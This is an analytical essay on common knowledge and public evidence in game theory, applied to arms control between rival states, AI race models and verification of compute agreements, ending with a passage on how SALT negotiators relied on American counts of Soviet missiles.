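# Public Evidence as Common Knowledge Between Rival States, from Arms Control to AI

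## What common knowledge is and why agreements may depend on it

In game theory and philosophy, a fact is common knowledge among a group if every member knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that they know that, and so on without end. It is mutual knowledge if every member knows it, whether or not anyone knows that the others do. The distinction matters when one party's best action depends on what it expects another to do, as when two rival states decide whether to limit a weapon or a technology. Each government may be privately sure that a race is dangerous for both, but it may still race if it doubts that the other is sure, or doubts that the other believes it is sure.

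In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, and each student may think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone has heard it. Such an announcement can change what people do even when it tells nobody anything new. Suppose two diners at a picnic both have sauce on their faces, and neither can see their own. Each sees the other's face, so each already knows that somebody is messy. The cook then announces that somebody is messy and rings a bell repeatedly, asking anyone who is messy to wipe. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each diner then reasons that the other would have wiped at once on seeing a clean face, so their own face must be messy, and both wipe at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could have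 inferred this from the other's failure to wipe at the first ring.

### Lewis's public basis and Aumann's definition

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his analysis, common knowledge needs a public basis, which is a state of affairs, such as an announcement, that everyone has reason to believe holds. This basis must also give everyone reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it holds, and it must indicate the further fact at issue to everyone. If the parties know that they share standards of reasoning and background information, the infinitely many higher levels follow by implication, and nobody has to think through them. Lewis was writing about reasons to believe, and he later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because a belief that everyone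 shares in this way may still be false.

Evidence is public when it is open to all parties and each can see that the others have it too. Such evidence can serve as a basis for common knowledge, but the parties also need shared standards for interpreting it, and this is probably the condition rivals are least likely to meet. Two intelligence services can each know that the other has the same photograph and still not know what the other concludes from it.

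In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann published a mathematical definition of common knowledge. It starts with the set of all possible states of the world. For each party i and each state ω, H(i, ω) is the set of states that party i cannot tell apart from ω with the information it has. Party i knows a fact at ω if the fact holds in every state in H(i, ω). A chain starts at ω and moves at each step to a state that some party, not necessarily the same one each time, cannot tell apart from the current state. The fact is common knowledge at ω if and only if it holds in every state that such a chain can reach, however long the chain.

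Aumann used the definition to prove the agreement theorem. If two parties start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those current probabilities must be equal, even if the parties have seen different private information. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two parties who keep telling each other their estimates will eventually agree.

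This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption of common priors. Suppose one government starts out thinking it 50 percent likely that an unrestrained race would end in disaster, and the other thinks it 10 percent likely. Both read a new scientific study, each knows the other has read it, and both accept that such findings would be four times as likely if the danger were real as if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the first government moves to 80 percent and the second to about 31 percent. All of this can be common knowledge, and they still disagree. Defenders of the assumption argue that differences in belief should come only from differences in information, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the reply that this merely restates the assumption. Common priors seem a strong assumption for two states with different histories and doctrines.

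### A worked example

Suppose each of two states must either restrain itself or race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers show what a state gets.

| | Other state restrains | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | −3 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the probability a state assigns to its rival showing restraint. The state's expected value is 3q − 3(1 − q) = 6q − 3 from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) = q + 1 from racing. Restraint is at least as good as racing when q is at least 0.8. A government that is 70 percent confident that its rival will show restraint expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.7 from racing, so it races.

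A state that is sure of its rival's restraint prefers to restrain too, since 3 beats 2, so it would race only for fear of restraining alone. The threshold depends on how bad that outcome is, and would fall from 80 percent to 50 percent if the lone restrainer got 0 instead of −3. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither state would want to change course given what the other is doing. Because the rival faces the same choice, a government also has to judge whether the rival is at least 80 percent confident that the government will restrain. That confidence depends on what the rival thinks the government believes, and so on.

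### The electronic mail game

The best-known argument that a few levels of this are not enough comes from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) describes two players who exchange automatic messages about which of two games they are in. The version here changes the payoffs to fit the example above, and otherwise follows a variant in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017). The philosopher Harvey Lederman uses that variant to argue for a conclusion discussed below.

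Suppose the danger is equally likely to be real or not. If it is real, the payoffs are those in the table. If it is not, racing is better whatever the other side does, with a payoff of, say, 1, compared with −3 for restraint. Only state A learns directly whether the danger is real. If it is, A's computer sends a message to state B. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each state then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and chooses between racing and restraint.

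If there is no danger, A races.

Suppose B has received nothing. Either there is no danger, or there is one and A's message was lost. B puts the chance of no danger at 1/(1 + ε), which is 10/11 if one message in ten fails. Restraint would make B lose 4 points if there is no danger and gain at most 1 if there is, so B races.

Suppose A knows of the danger, has sent its message and has heard nothing back. Either the message failed, with probability ε, or it arrived and B's confirmation failed, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that A's message failed is ε divided by ε + (1 − ε)ε, which simplifies to 1/(2 − ε) and is always more than one half. With ε at 0.1, it is about 0.53. A has worked out that B races if it has received nothing, so the probability that B holds back is at most 0.47. That is far short of 0.8, so A races even though it knows the danger is real.

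Suppose B has received and confirmed A's message but heard nothing more. B now knows of the danger too, but either its confirmation or A's next message failed to arrive. By the same arithmetic, the chance that the confirmation failed is 1/(2 − ε). If it did, A has heard nothing back and, as the previous step showed, races. Given that chance, B races as well. The same reasoning applies to A after two messages, to B after two, and so on for every higher count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets out the induction for Rubinstein's original game.

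More reliable equipment does not solve the problem. If only one message in a thousand fails, an exchange about a real danger averages 999 delivered messages, and the two sides share hundreds of levels of knowledge about it. Yet the side whose last message went unanswered still puts the chance that this message failed at just over one half, and both sides still race. The danger is not common knowledge under Aumann's definition, because after any finite number of messages, a chain of states that one side or the other cannot tell apart leads back to the state in which there is no danger.

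### Why common p-belief rescues coordination

People do coordinate over imperfect channels, so something weaker than common knowledge must often be enough. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) proposed the now-standard candidate, common p-belief, which allows some doubt at each level. A fact is common p-belief if every party believes it with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that every party does so, and so on without end.

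The long exchange of confirmations has the opposite pattern, in which certainty holds for a number of levels and then confidence drops below one half. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, prove that under such a system the key fact never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, no matter how many messages arrive. They then consider a system without confirmations, in which A sends one message if it learns of a danger and B does not answer. When that message arrives, B is certain of the danger, A is 1 − ε sure that B has heard, and neither has to wonder whether a later message got through. The danger is therefore common (1 − ε)-belief.

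With ε at 0.1, this is enough for the worked example. A restrains whenever it learns of the danger, because it is 90 percent sure that B has the message and needs to be only 80 percent sure. B restrains if it receives the message, because it then knows A is restraining. Both restrain in nine out of ten dangerous cases, and in the tenth A restrains alone and loses 3. The arrangement holds as long as no more than one message in five fails. Adding confirmations makes it fail here, even though they look like a safeguard, because they give each side something further to wait for.

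*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015), a set of lecture notes on Monderer and Samet's work, gives the general result behind this example. If each party's action is its best choice whenever it gives probability p or more to the others playing their part, there is an equilibrium in which they play those actions wherever the payoffs are common p-belief. Mutual restraint in the example meets that condition with p at 0.8. Restraint is then possible but not certain, because two states that expect each other to race will both race, and neither is making a mistake.

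Morris and Shin also give reasons to expect rivals to find this harder than allies do. Two generals under one commander can coordinate with almost any reliable message, because they follow the plan even when one of them would rather not. Parties who share the loss when one of them acts alone need less confidence in each other. If the confidence they need falls below one half, they can coordinate through any channel, provided the danger was very likely to begin with. Rival states have no common commander, and a state that restrains itself alone bears the whole loss.

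The number of options also matters. Morris and Shin imagine two friends who want to meet somewhere along a street, preferably at one end in dry weather and at the other in wet. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with a small probability ε. Each does best by going to a weighted average of the places where the other might be. In dry weather, for example, the first friend goes to (1 − ε) times the other's dry-forecast spot plus ε times the wet-forecast spot. When both reason this way, the only stable convention is to meet at the same place whatever the weather, however small ε is. A ceiling on missiles or chips is also chosen from a long range of numbers, so if the analogy holds, a simple promise to stop may survive imperfect information better than a limit that varies with circumstances.

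### Lederman's doubts

Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, doubts that any of this shows common knowledge to be necessary. He distinguishes it from what he calls public information, the openness of a situation. For example, when two people dining together hear a quarrel break out at the next table and exchange a grimace, the quarrel is public information between them. Many philosophers hold that such openness requires common knowledge, or would produce it among ideal reasoners. They argue from a series of cases in which a teacher whispers a fact to each student, then also whispers that everyone has been told the fact, then that everyone has been told that too. Each whisper adds a level of knowledge, but the fact still does not seem public, so it seems that no finite number of levels is enough.

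Lederman finds two gaps in this argument. First, people get lost in sentences with many nested attitudes, so the students may never reach the level that the whisper is supposed to give them. In the experiments he cites, people did no better than chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. Second, the openness may depend on something else, such as whether the situation is familiar.

The unravelling in the electronic mail game needs the players to have common knowledge that both are rational. In *Two Paradoxes*, Lederman argues that this is the assumption to give up, or at least one of several candidates. Suppose B thinks it at least 80 percent likely that A's government restrains whenever it learns of a danger, without waiting for confirmation. B then restrains after a single message. If A is in fact calculating and knows that B thinks this way, A restrains once a confirmation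 shows that B has received the message. Lederman builds a model of this kind and points to several laboratory studies in which many people coordinate after only a few messages. He also repeats Rubinstein's observation that rational players can coordinate if the exchange must stop at some fixed number of messages, as real exchanges do.

Lederman's most radical claim, in *Uncommon Knowledge*, is that people may never have even an approximation of common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument with two people looking at a mast three metres tall. Each must allow that the mast may look a centimetre shorter to the other, who must allow the same in turn, and the chain of doubts continues down to a mast of one metre. Daniel Immerman has replied that the chain stops wherever both people know that certain heights are impossible.

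This dispute matters less for arms agreements than one might expect, because each state in the example must still be 80 percent confident of the other's restraint. Common p-belief is one way to reach that confidence. If Lederman is right, a reputation for restraint or a handful of ordinary exchanges may be another.

### When shared facts change nothing

This reasoning applies to states that would like to restrain if they could count on each other. If a state racing against a restrained rival gets 4 in the table instead of 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better than restraint against both a restrained rival (4 against 3) and a racing one (1 against −3). The calculation that gave a required probability of 0.8 now gives 4/3, and since no probability can exceed 1, no evidence can make restraint the better choice. Even if the danger, both arsenals and the whole table are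 common knowledge, both states will race, though both would be better off if neither did.

David Hume described a similar trap in 1740. Two farmers need each other's help with harvests that ripen at different times. The farmer whose corn ripens later can see that the neighbour, once helped, would gain nothing by returning the favour, so neither helps and both lose corn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the failure to what the farmers know about each other, since each is rational and knows that the other is too.

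Repetition changes this if cheating comes to light. Suppose the two states play the dilemma repeatedly, with each round counting for 90 percent as much as the one before, and each state either always races or restrains until it sees the other race. If racing is discovered after one round, a cheat gains briefly and then faces a lasting race, while a state that restrained loses little. Restraint is then the better plan for a state that sees at least a 0.19 chance that the other will follow it too. The required confidence rises to 0.68 if racing stays hidden for five rounds, and to 0.98 at ten. At eleven rounds, no level of confidence is enough, and the original dilemma returns.

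Repetition with good monitoring therefore turns the dilemma back into a problem of confidence, where shared evidence can help again. Public evidence is better here too, because a state that responds to a violation it detected secretly may look to the other side, and to third parties, like the one that broke the agreement.

### Three facts that states may need to share

An agreement may depend on common knowledge of three facts. The first is that a danger exists. This determines which payoff table applies, the only uncertain fact in the electronic mail game. The second is what each side has. An agreement to freeze or cut those holdings needs a baseline, the agreed count from which the parties measure limits. The third is whether each side is complying. Verification, the process of judging whether a party is keeping an agreement, determines how long cheating can stay hidden, and so how much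 confidence a state needs to restrain itself.

Evidence about one of these may not help with the others. Two governments can accept the same science about a danger without revealing any weapons, and a weapons count that both accept today does not show what either will build next year. The evidence can come from one side alone. In the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, negotiators had to use American figures for Soviet missiles. More evidence is not always better, because in some models information about a rival's position makes a race worse.

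Much of the public data on artificial intelligence, including estimates of each country's computing power and test results for the most capable models, comes from the United States or its allies. The question is for which of these three facts, if any, the United States and China can both rely on such data and expect each other to do so.

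## When information about a rival helps restraint and when it feeds a race

In the worked example, better information could only help, because each government needed to know only whether its rival would hold back. Real governments also learn how strong a rival is, whether the technology both are pursuing will work, and where the rival is vulnerable. Models of races differ on the effect of such knowledge, largely because their players learn different facts.

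### Knowing who is ahead

The best-known warning about information is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures the enmity between the teams.

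Suppose two teams' capabilities are public. The leader has an advantage of Δ and chooses a safety level s, the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. To overtake, the weaker team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of the same amount. If it accepts defeat, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is the better choice if s is above Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e, or chooses full safety if its advantage is greater than e. With full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.5 produces a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 produces a 90 percent chance.

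The average danger depends on what the teams know. The table gives this average for two cases, assuming every capability in the stated range is equally likely.

| What each team knows | Full enmity (e = 1), capabilities from 0 to 2 | Half enmity (e = 0.5), capabilities from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

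Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that information makes the race more dangerous. The first case fits that conclusion at every step, and the second fits it only in part. In the second, ignorance is still safest, but teams that already know their own strength become less dangerous when they learn their rival's. Governments usually know more about their own programmes than about a rival's, so the last two rows are probably the relevant comparison, and the danger can rise or fall between them.

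Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) compare the same three states of knowledge in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a lead makes victory more likely without guaranteeing it. Publishing capabilities leads rivals to take more risks if they discover that they are close, but lets them take more precautions if they discover that they are far apart. Races in which a small lead nearly decides the outcome are usually the most dangerous.

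*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on how people react to a visible rival. Pairs of people recruited online played companies in a technology race. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, compared with 1 or 2 units for a typical round. However, a winner who had played Unsafe in every round faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. Playing Unsafe half the time halved that risk.

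The analysis covers 338 players. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent version and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent versions. The preregistered predictions failed. Players were no safer at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The main findings come from later, exploratory analysis. In the fullest statistical model, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just done so (p = 0.002).

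The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the model left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking than to the claim in the paper's title. Every player could see the rival's position, choices and accumulated risk, so the results don't show whether hiding this information would have made the race safer.

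These race models leave out a danger of secrecy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rival governments are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. They could then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

### Seeing a rival stop

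At Davos in January 2026, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why firms with such preferences might still race, and note that their model may also apply to the United States and China. In the model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While the frontier is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. Once both stop, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

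If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. Beyond some level of technology, the extra profit from going further is not worth the risk, even to a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Observation helps here because it lets each firm respond to the other's decision to stop. In Armstrong's model, the teams choose their safety levels once and simultaneously, so no team can respond to another's restraint.

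Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop arrives late. Until it arrives, the firm that stopped first loses ground and is still exposed to the disaster. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever, although equilibria in which they stop also exist. In the paper's numerical example, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. Disaster would strike after an average of one unit of racing, so only very slow monitoring has this effect.

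With faster news, every equilibrium in the example ends the race eventually. But each firm wants the other to stop first, so both hold out in a war of attrition. The faster the news, the less a firm gains by outlasting its rival and the sooner the contest ends.

The problem is worse if each firm suspects that the other may be unwilling ever to stop. The firms then have two ways to end the race. They can stop together at an expected time, or one can stop first and count on a reasonable rival to follow. Fast monitoring helps the second method because the rival can respond sooner, but it undermines the first because each firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other has really stopped, much as each side waited for confirmations in the electronic mail game.

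In the same example, suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is reasonable at about 8 percent. The firms can stop together if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, and stopping first is worthwhile if the delay is shorter than about 0.56. Between those values, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, but only within a narrow band of deep distrust. The gap between the two methods closes when the chance of a reasonable rival is above roughly 12 percent, and no speed of monitoring is enough when it is below about 5 percent.

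### Knowing what the technology can do

Evidence can also concern the technology itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. The model assigns racing a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. The result depends on the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm of losing control of the AI relative to the value of winning safely, and technological uncertainty.

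If losing control would be harmful enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If they expect little harm from it and are nearly level, both race. In some cases between these extremes, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so, as in the worked example. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

When there is little uncertainty, a state with a clear lead is confident of winning and the weaker state becomes desperate. Doubling the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 on the model's scale widens the range of conditions under which a pause is rational, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. The paper describes this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in the model it mainly weakens the link between having a lead and winning. Convincing evidence that superintelligence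 is feasible might therefore encourage racing less than the paper suggests if the likely winner remained in doubt.

Evidence about the danger has the opposite effect. If both governments conclude that losing control would do more harm than they had assumed, a pause becomes easier to sustain. The same scientific report could contain evidence that powerful AI is close and that nobody knows how to control it. The model does not show, in general, which finding would have more effect.

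Such a report could also be wrong. *Social Value of Public Information* (Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, 2002) examines this problem with a model in which many people each choose a number. Each person wants their number to be close to an unknown true value and to the numbers others choose. Each has a private estimate of the true value, and everyone sees the same public estimate.

Suppose the public and private estimates are equally precise. Someone who cares only about the truth gives them equal weight. But if matching others counts for three-quarters of the payoff, people in equilibrium put 80 percent of the weight on the public estimate, because it is also the best guide to what others will do. An error in the public estimate therefore moves everyone in the same direction, whereas errors in private estimates largely cancel out across the group.

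A poor public estimate can therefore be worse than none. With the same payoffs, this happens when the public estimate's precision, the inverse of its variance, is less than half that of people's private estimates. If it is one-eighth as precise as they are, the average squared error is a third higher than with no public estimate. The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that public information is seldom that much less precise than private information. His reply works well for central banks but less well for states with large intelligence services, whose secret estimates may be much better than anything published.

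The result applies only partly to rival states. In the 2002 model, matching others does not benefit the group as a whole, whereas two states that both hold back gain a great deal from matching. They might reasonably accept a less accurate estimate because both can use it. The danger would be greatest if both relied on an estimate with a large error, such as one that missed a hidden arsenal or exaggerated a lead.

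### The cost of being watched

So far, this section has assumed that states can disclose information without risking their security. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to agreement is the transparency–security trade-off. Inspections that show whether a state is complying may also show its rival how to attack it.

The basic model has one state that could arm and another that monitors it. In each period, the first state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to invest in weapons. Investment may take several periods to succeed, and the monitoring state may detect it before then. If an agreement breaks down, the two sides fight or arm against each other.

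Suppose an attempt to arm costs 0.2 points and has a 20 percent chance of success in each period, and success would leave the state 4 points better off than being caught. The expected gain from cheating is then 0.2 × 4 − 0.2, or 0.6. Suppose the agreement can also offer the state a benefit of 1 point for complying. The state loses this benefit if it succeeds in arming, since the new weapons become obvious, or if it fails and the other side detects the attempt. If the probability of detection is τ, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.8τ. Ignoring discounting, the state does no better by cheating than by complying if τ is at least 0.5.

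An arms control agreement requires a minimum level of transparency, enough to deter cheating. If satellites and spies can provide it, the states can make an agreement without inspections. If not, the arming state has to open up, but only to a point. Beyond that maximum, the monitoring state would gain more from using what it has learned, by attacking or by building the right weapons in response, than from keeping the agreement. Agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

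They test the theory on three sets of negotiations, covering arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. One is the dispute over Iraq's weapons between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his security. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how Saddam was protected. The United States was trying to bring down his government, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

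The case shows clearly why a state with no weapons might refuse inspection. It explains less convincingly why the two sides reached no agreement, because a government committed to removing Saddam may not have wanted a settlement that left him in power.

The second test is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so newspapers and spies could monitor them. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. It feared friends as well as rivals learning this, because France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

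The third test is the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with the success of the first strategic arms talks, after an earlier proposal for a freeze had failed. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed more than satellites, because those missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty relied on more limited inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Inspections looked like less of a security risk partly because the engineering had improved and partly because Soviet leaders had decided that their generals objected mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

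*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why the trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing secrets is harsher for some technologies than for others. It considers how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology (integration). Outsiders need more access to detect cheating when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. The paper applies this argument to 24 weapons technologies in 29 episodes.

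| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement: long-range missiles from 1970 | Inspections are risky but less necessary: aircraft and warships |
| **Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspections are necessary but tolerable: nuclear technology | Almost no agreements: drones and cyber weapons |

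Only long-range missiles and early space technology ever fell in the most favourable group, so the evidence for that part of the theory is thin. A technology can also change groups over time. Satellites began with a few specialised uses, but space technology later became widespread and hard to classify. The study excludes components such as microprocessors because they are not weapons in themselves, so it does not directly test the theory on AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe expect that most of the excluded technologies would fall in the least favourable group, but they add that states often have little reason to limit such technologies.

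### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Better sensors and analysis may ease the trade-off by revealing more from a distance, but Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that with AI they could also make it worse. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. To check the declarations, monitors might want records of where chips are, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. A rival could combine these records with satellite images, hiring data and publications to infer when a laboratory will finish its next model or how quickly a country could mobilise its data centres. It could also store the records and analyse them later with more capable AI.

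Fear of spying leads the monitored state to provide less data. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the monitored state more afraid of spying. According to Daley, better analysis speeds up this loop because it improves both detection and spying. The 1963 dispute over how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed is a warning that technical evidence alone cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable.

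In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis makes agreement easier by raising the chance of detecting a violation without inspections, but harder by making each inspection more revealing. Either effect could be larger. The loop is most likely where analysts can learn little from outside and need the monitored state's own records. Outsiders can learn something about large data centres without permission, because the sites are visible and use a great deal of power, but they can't tell whether a particular training run is above a limit.

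Daley proposes systems that can show compliance while letting the inspected state check what else the systems have collected. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in a few narrow tasks, but not yet against a determined government. The whole argument also assumes that both states want early warning of each other's progress. A state that expected a lasting and decisive advantage would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

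### The politics behind an agreement

Vaynman's more recent book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role. It argues that adversaries become more likely to reach arms control agreements when domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, makes the future uncertain. States that had relied on an informal understanding may then want a written agreement with only light monitoring as a hedge. States that had expected each other to cheat may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

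A treaty is most useful to a government that is unsure whether its rival will show restraint, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that states must become more certain about each other before they can agree. A government that is sure of its rival's restraint has little need for a treaty, and one that is sure its rival will cheat will not sign. In the worked example, political change in the rival state might raise a government's confidence in that state's restraint from 20 percent to 50 percent. That is still short of the required 80 percent, but close enough for verification to make up the difference.

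The 1987 missile treaty fits both explanations. The second round of talks began in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and during it the negotiators found a safer way to inspect. Moscow might not have reconsidered its generals' objections without the new leader, and the United States might not have accepted its own proposal without the narrower inspections. If Vaynman is right, better evidence may go unused for years until politics changes, and its value depends on its being ready when that happens.

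### When disclosure is likely to help

Disclosure can help only if both states could be persuaded to hold back. It is most likely to help when it shows what a rival has chosen to do, such as stopping a programme or staying below a limit, before the rival could gain much by cheating. The monitored state must also be able to provide the evidence without revealing much else.

Information about who is ahead is riskier. It may calm a lopsided race, but it can make a close one more dangerous, especially if a small lead would be decisive. It may still be worth publishing if both governments would otherwise be likely to badly misjudge the balance of power.

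An estimate of how many AI chips a rival owns mainly shows which state is ahead, which can feed a race, unless the two states have agreed on a limit. The estimate can then also support restraint by showing whether the rival is complying, if it is accurate enough to distinguish a violation from an estimation error.

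## SALT, 1969–1979: Soviet missiles counted in American figures

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union spent ten years negotiating limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. They mostly used American figures for both sides, because the Soviet delegation was unwilling to supply a count of Soviet weapons. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. A second round began in Geneva that November and ended with the SALT II treaty in June 1979.

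### What the Soviet negotiators knew

Soviet negotiators never volunteered a figure for their own nuclear arms, according to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington throughout the talks. They waited for the Americans to offer a number, then accepted it, rejected it or adjusted it a little. "All the numbers were American," he said, and so were the names of the weapons. *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994) records his remarks, which he made in May 1994 at a meeting of former officials from both countries at Musgrove, an estate in the American state of Georgia.

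He gave an example the next day, in a session whose transcript the National Security Archive holds. Soviet diplomats called one of their own bombers the Backfire, its Western name, because they did not know its Russian name. Dobrynin used the Western name even in secret telegrams to Moscow. He saw the aircraft only in a photograph in an American magazine. He once asked Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, why the negotiators could not visit a factory or an airfield to see what they were negotiating about, but the bombers were top secret.

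The Soviet government deliberately withheld facts about its weapons even from its own ambassadors, and the Americans kept bringing those facts up in the talks. *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Allison, 1974) describes an early session at which Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation and a deputy foreign minister for a decade, became confused about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile. The SS-9 was far larger. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the delegation's senior officer, interrupted to correct him, then urged a ranking American delegate to stop discussing Soviet hardware in such detail, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues." *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment Part II* (Anderson, 2021) reports that other Soviet officers made similar complaints.

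Tsypkin (1990), in *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military*, traces this secrecy to several sources. Stalin's purges had accused tens of thousands of officers of spying, so later generations learned that disclosing anything was dangerous. The German attack of 1941 had shown what an enemy could do with surprise, and secrecy also hid how weak the country was after the war. Secrecy also gave the armed forces influence. Dobrynin recalled that the military developed the negotiating positions, and that he had no basis for arguing when an officer told him which missile was equivalent to which. CNA (2024), an American research organisation, notes that the Russian military's role in policy still depends partly on whether it can monopolise the relevant information.

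Dobrynin was speaking fifteen years after the event, and he admitted to exaggerating parts of his account. His claim that the Soviet side never gave a figure cannot be quite right, because the Soviet side declared a full set of figures in 1979. A Soviet delegate to the first talks told the American broadcaster WGBH that both delegations had discussed the key problems of national security candidly. The talks may well have seemed candid to someone with access to military information. But the stories about Ogarkov and the other officers support Dobrynin's main point, that the Americans were telling Soviet diplomats about Soviet missiles.

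### Why an American count could serve both sides

The American figures came largely from satellites. A missile silo takes a long time to build and cannot move, so a country that photographs the same missile fields repeatedly can count the silos and notice new ones. Missile submarines and heavy bombers are also hard to hide. (Soldiers are much harder to count from orbit, which would matter in the troop talks that began in Vienna in 1973.)

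Each side could trust its own monitoring because it controlled the whole process. American officials had built the cameras, chosen the targets and interpreted the pictures, so they did not need to believe anything Moscow told them. Soviet officers could check an American figure against their own records. Both sides could therefore use a count that one side had produced alone.

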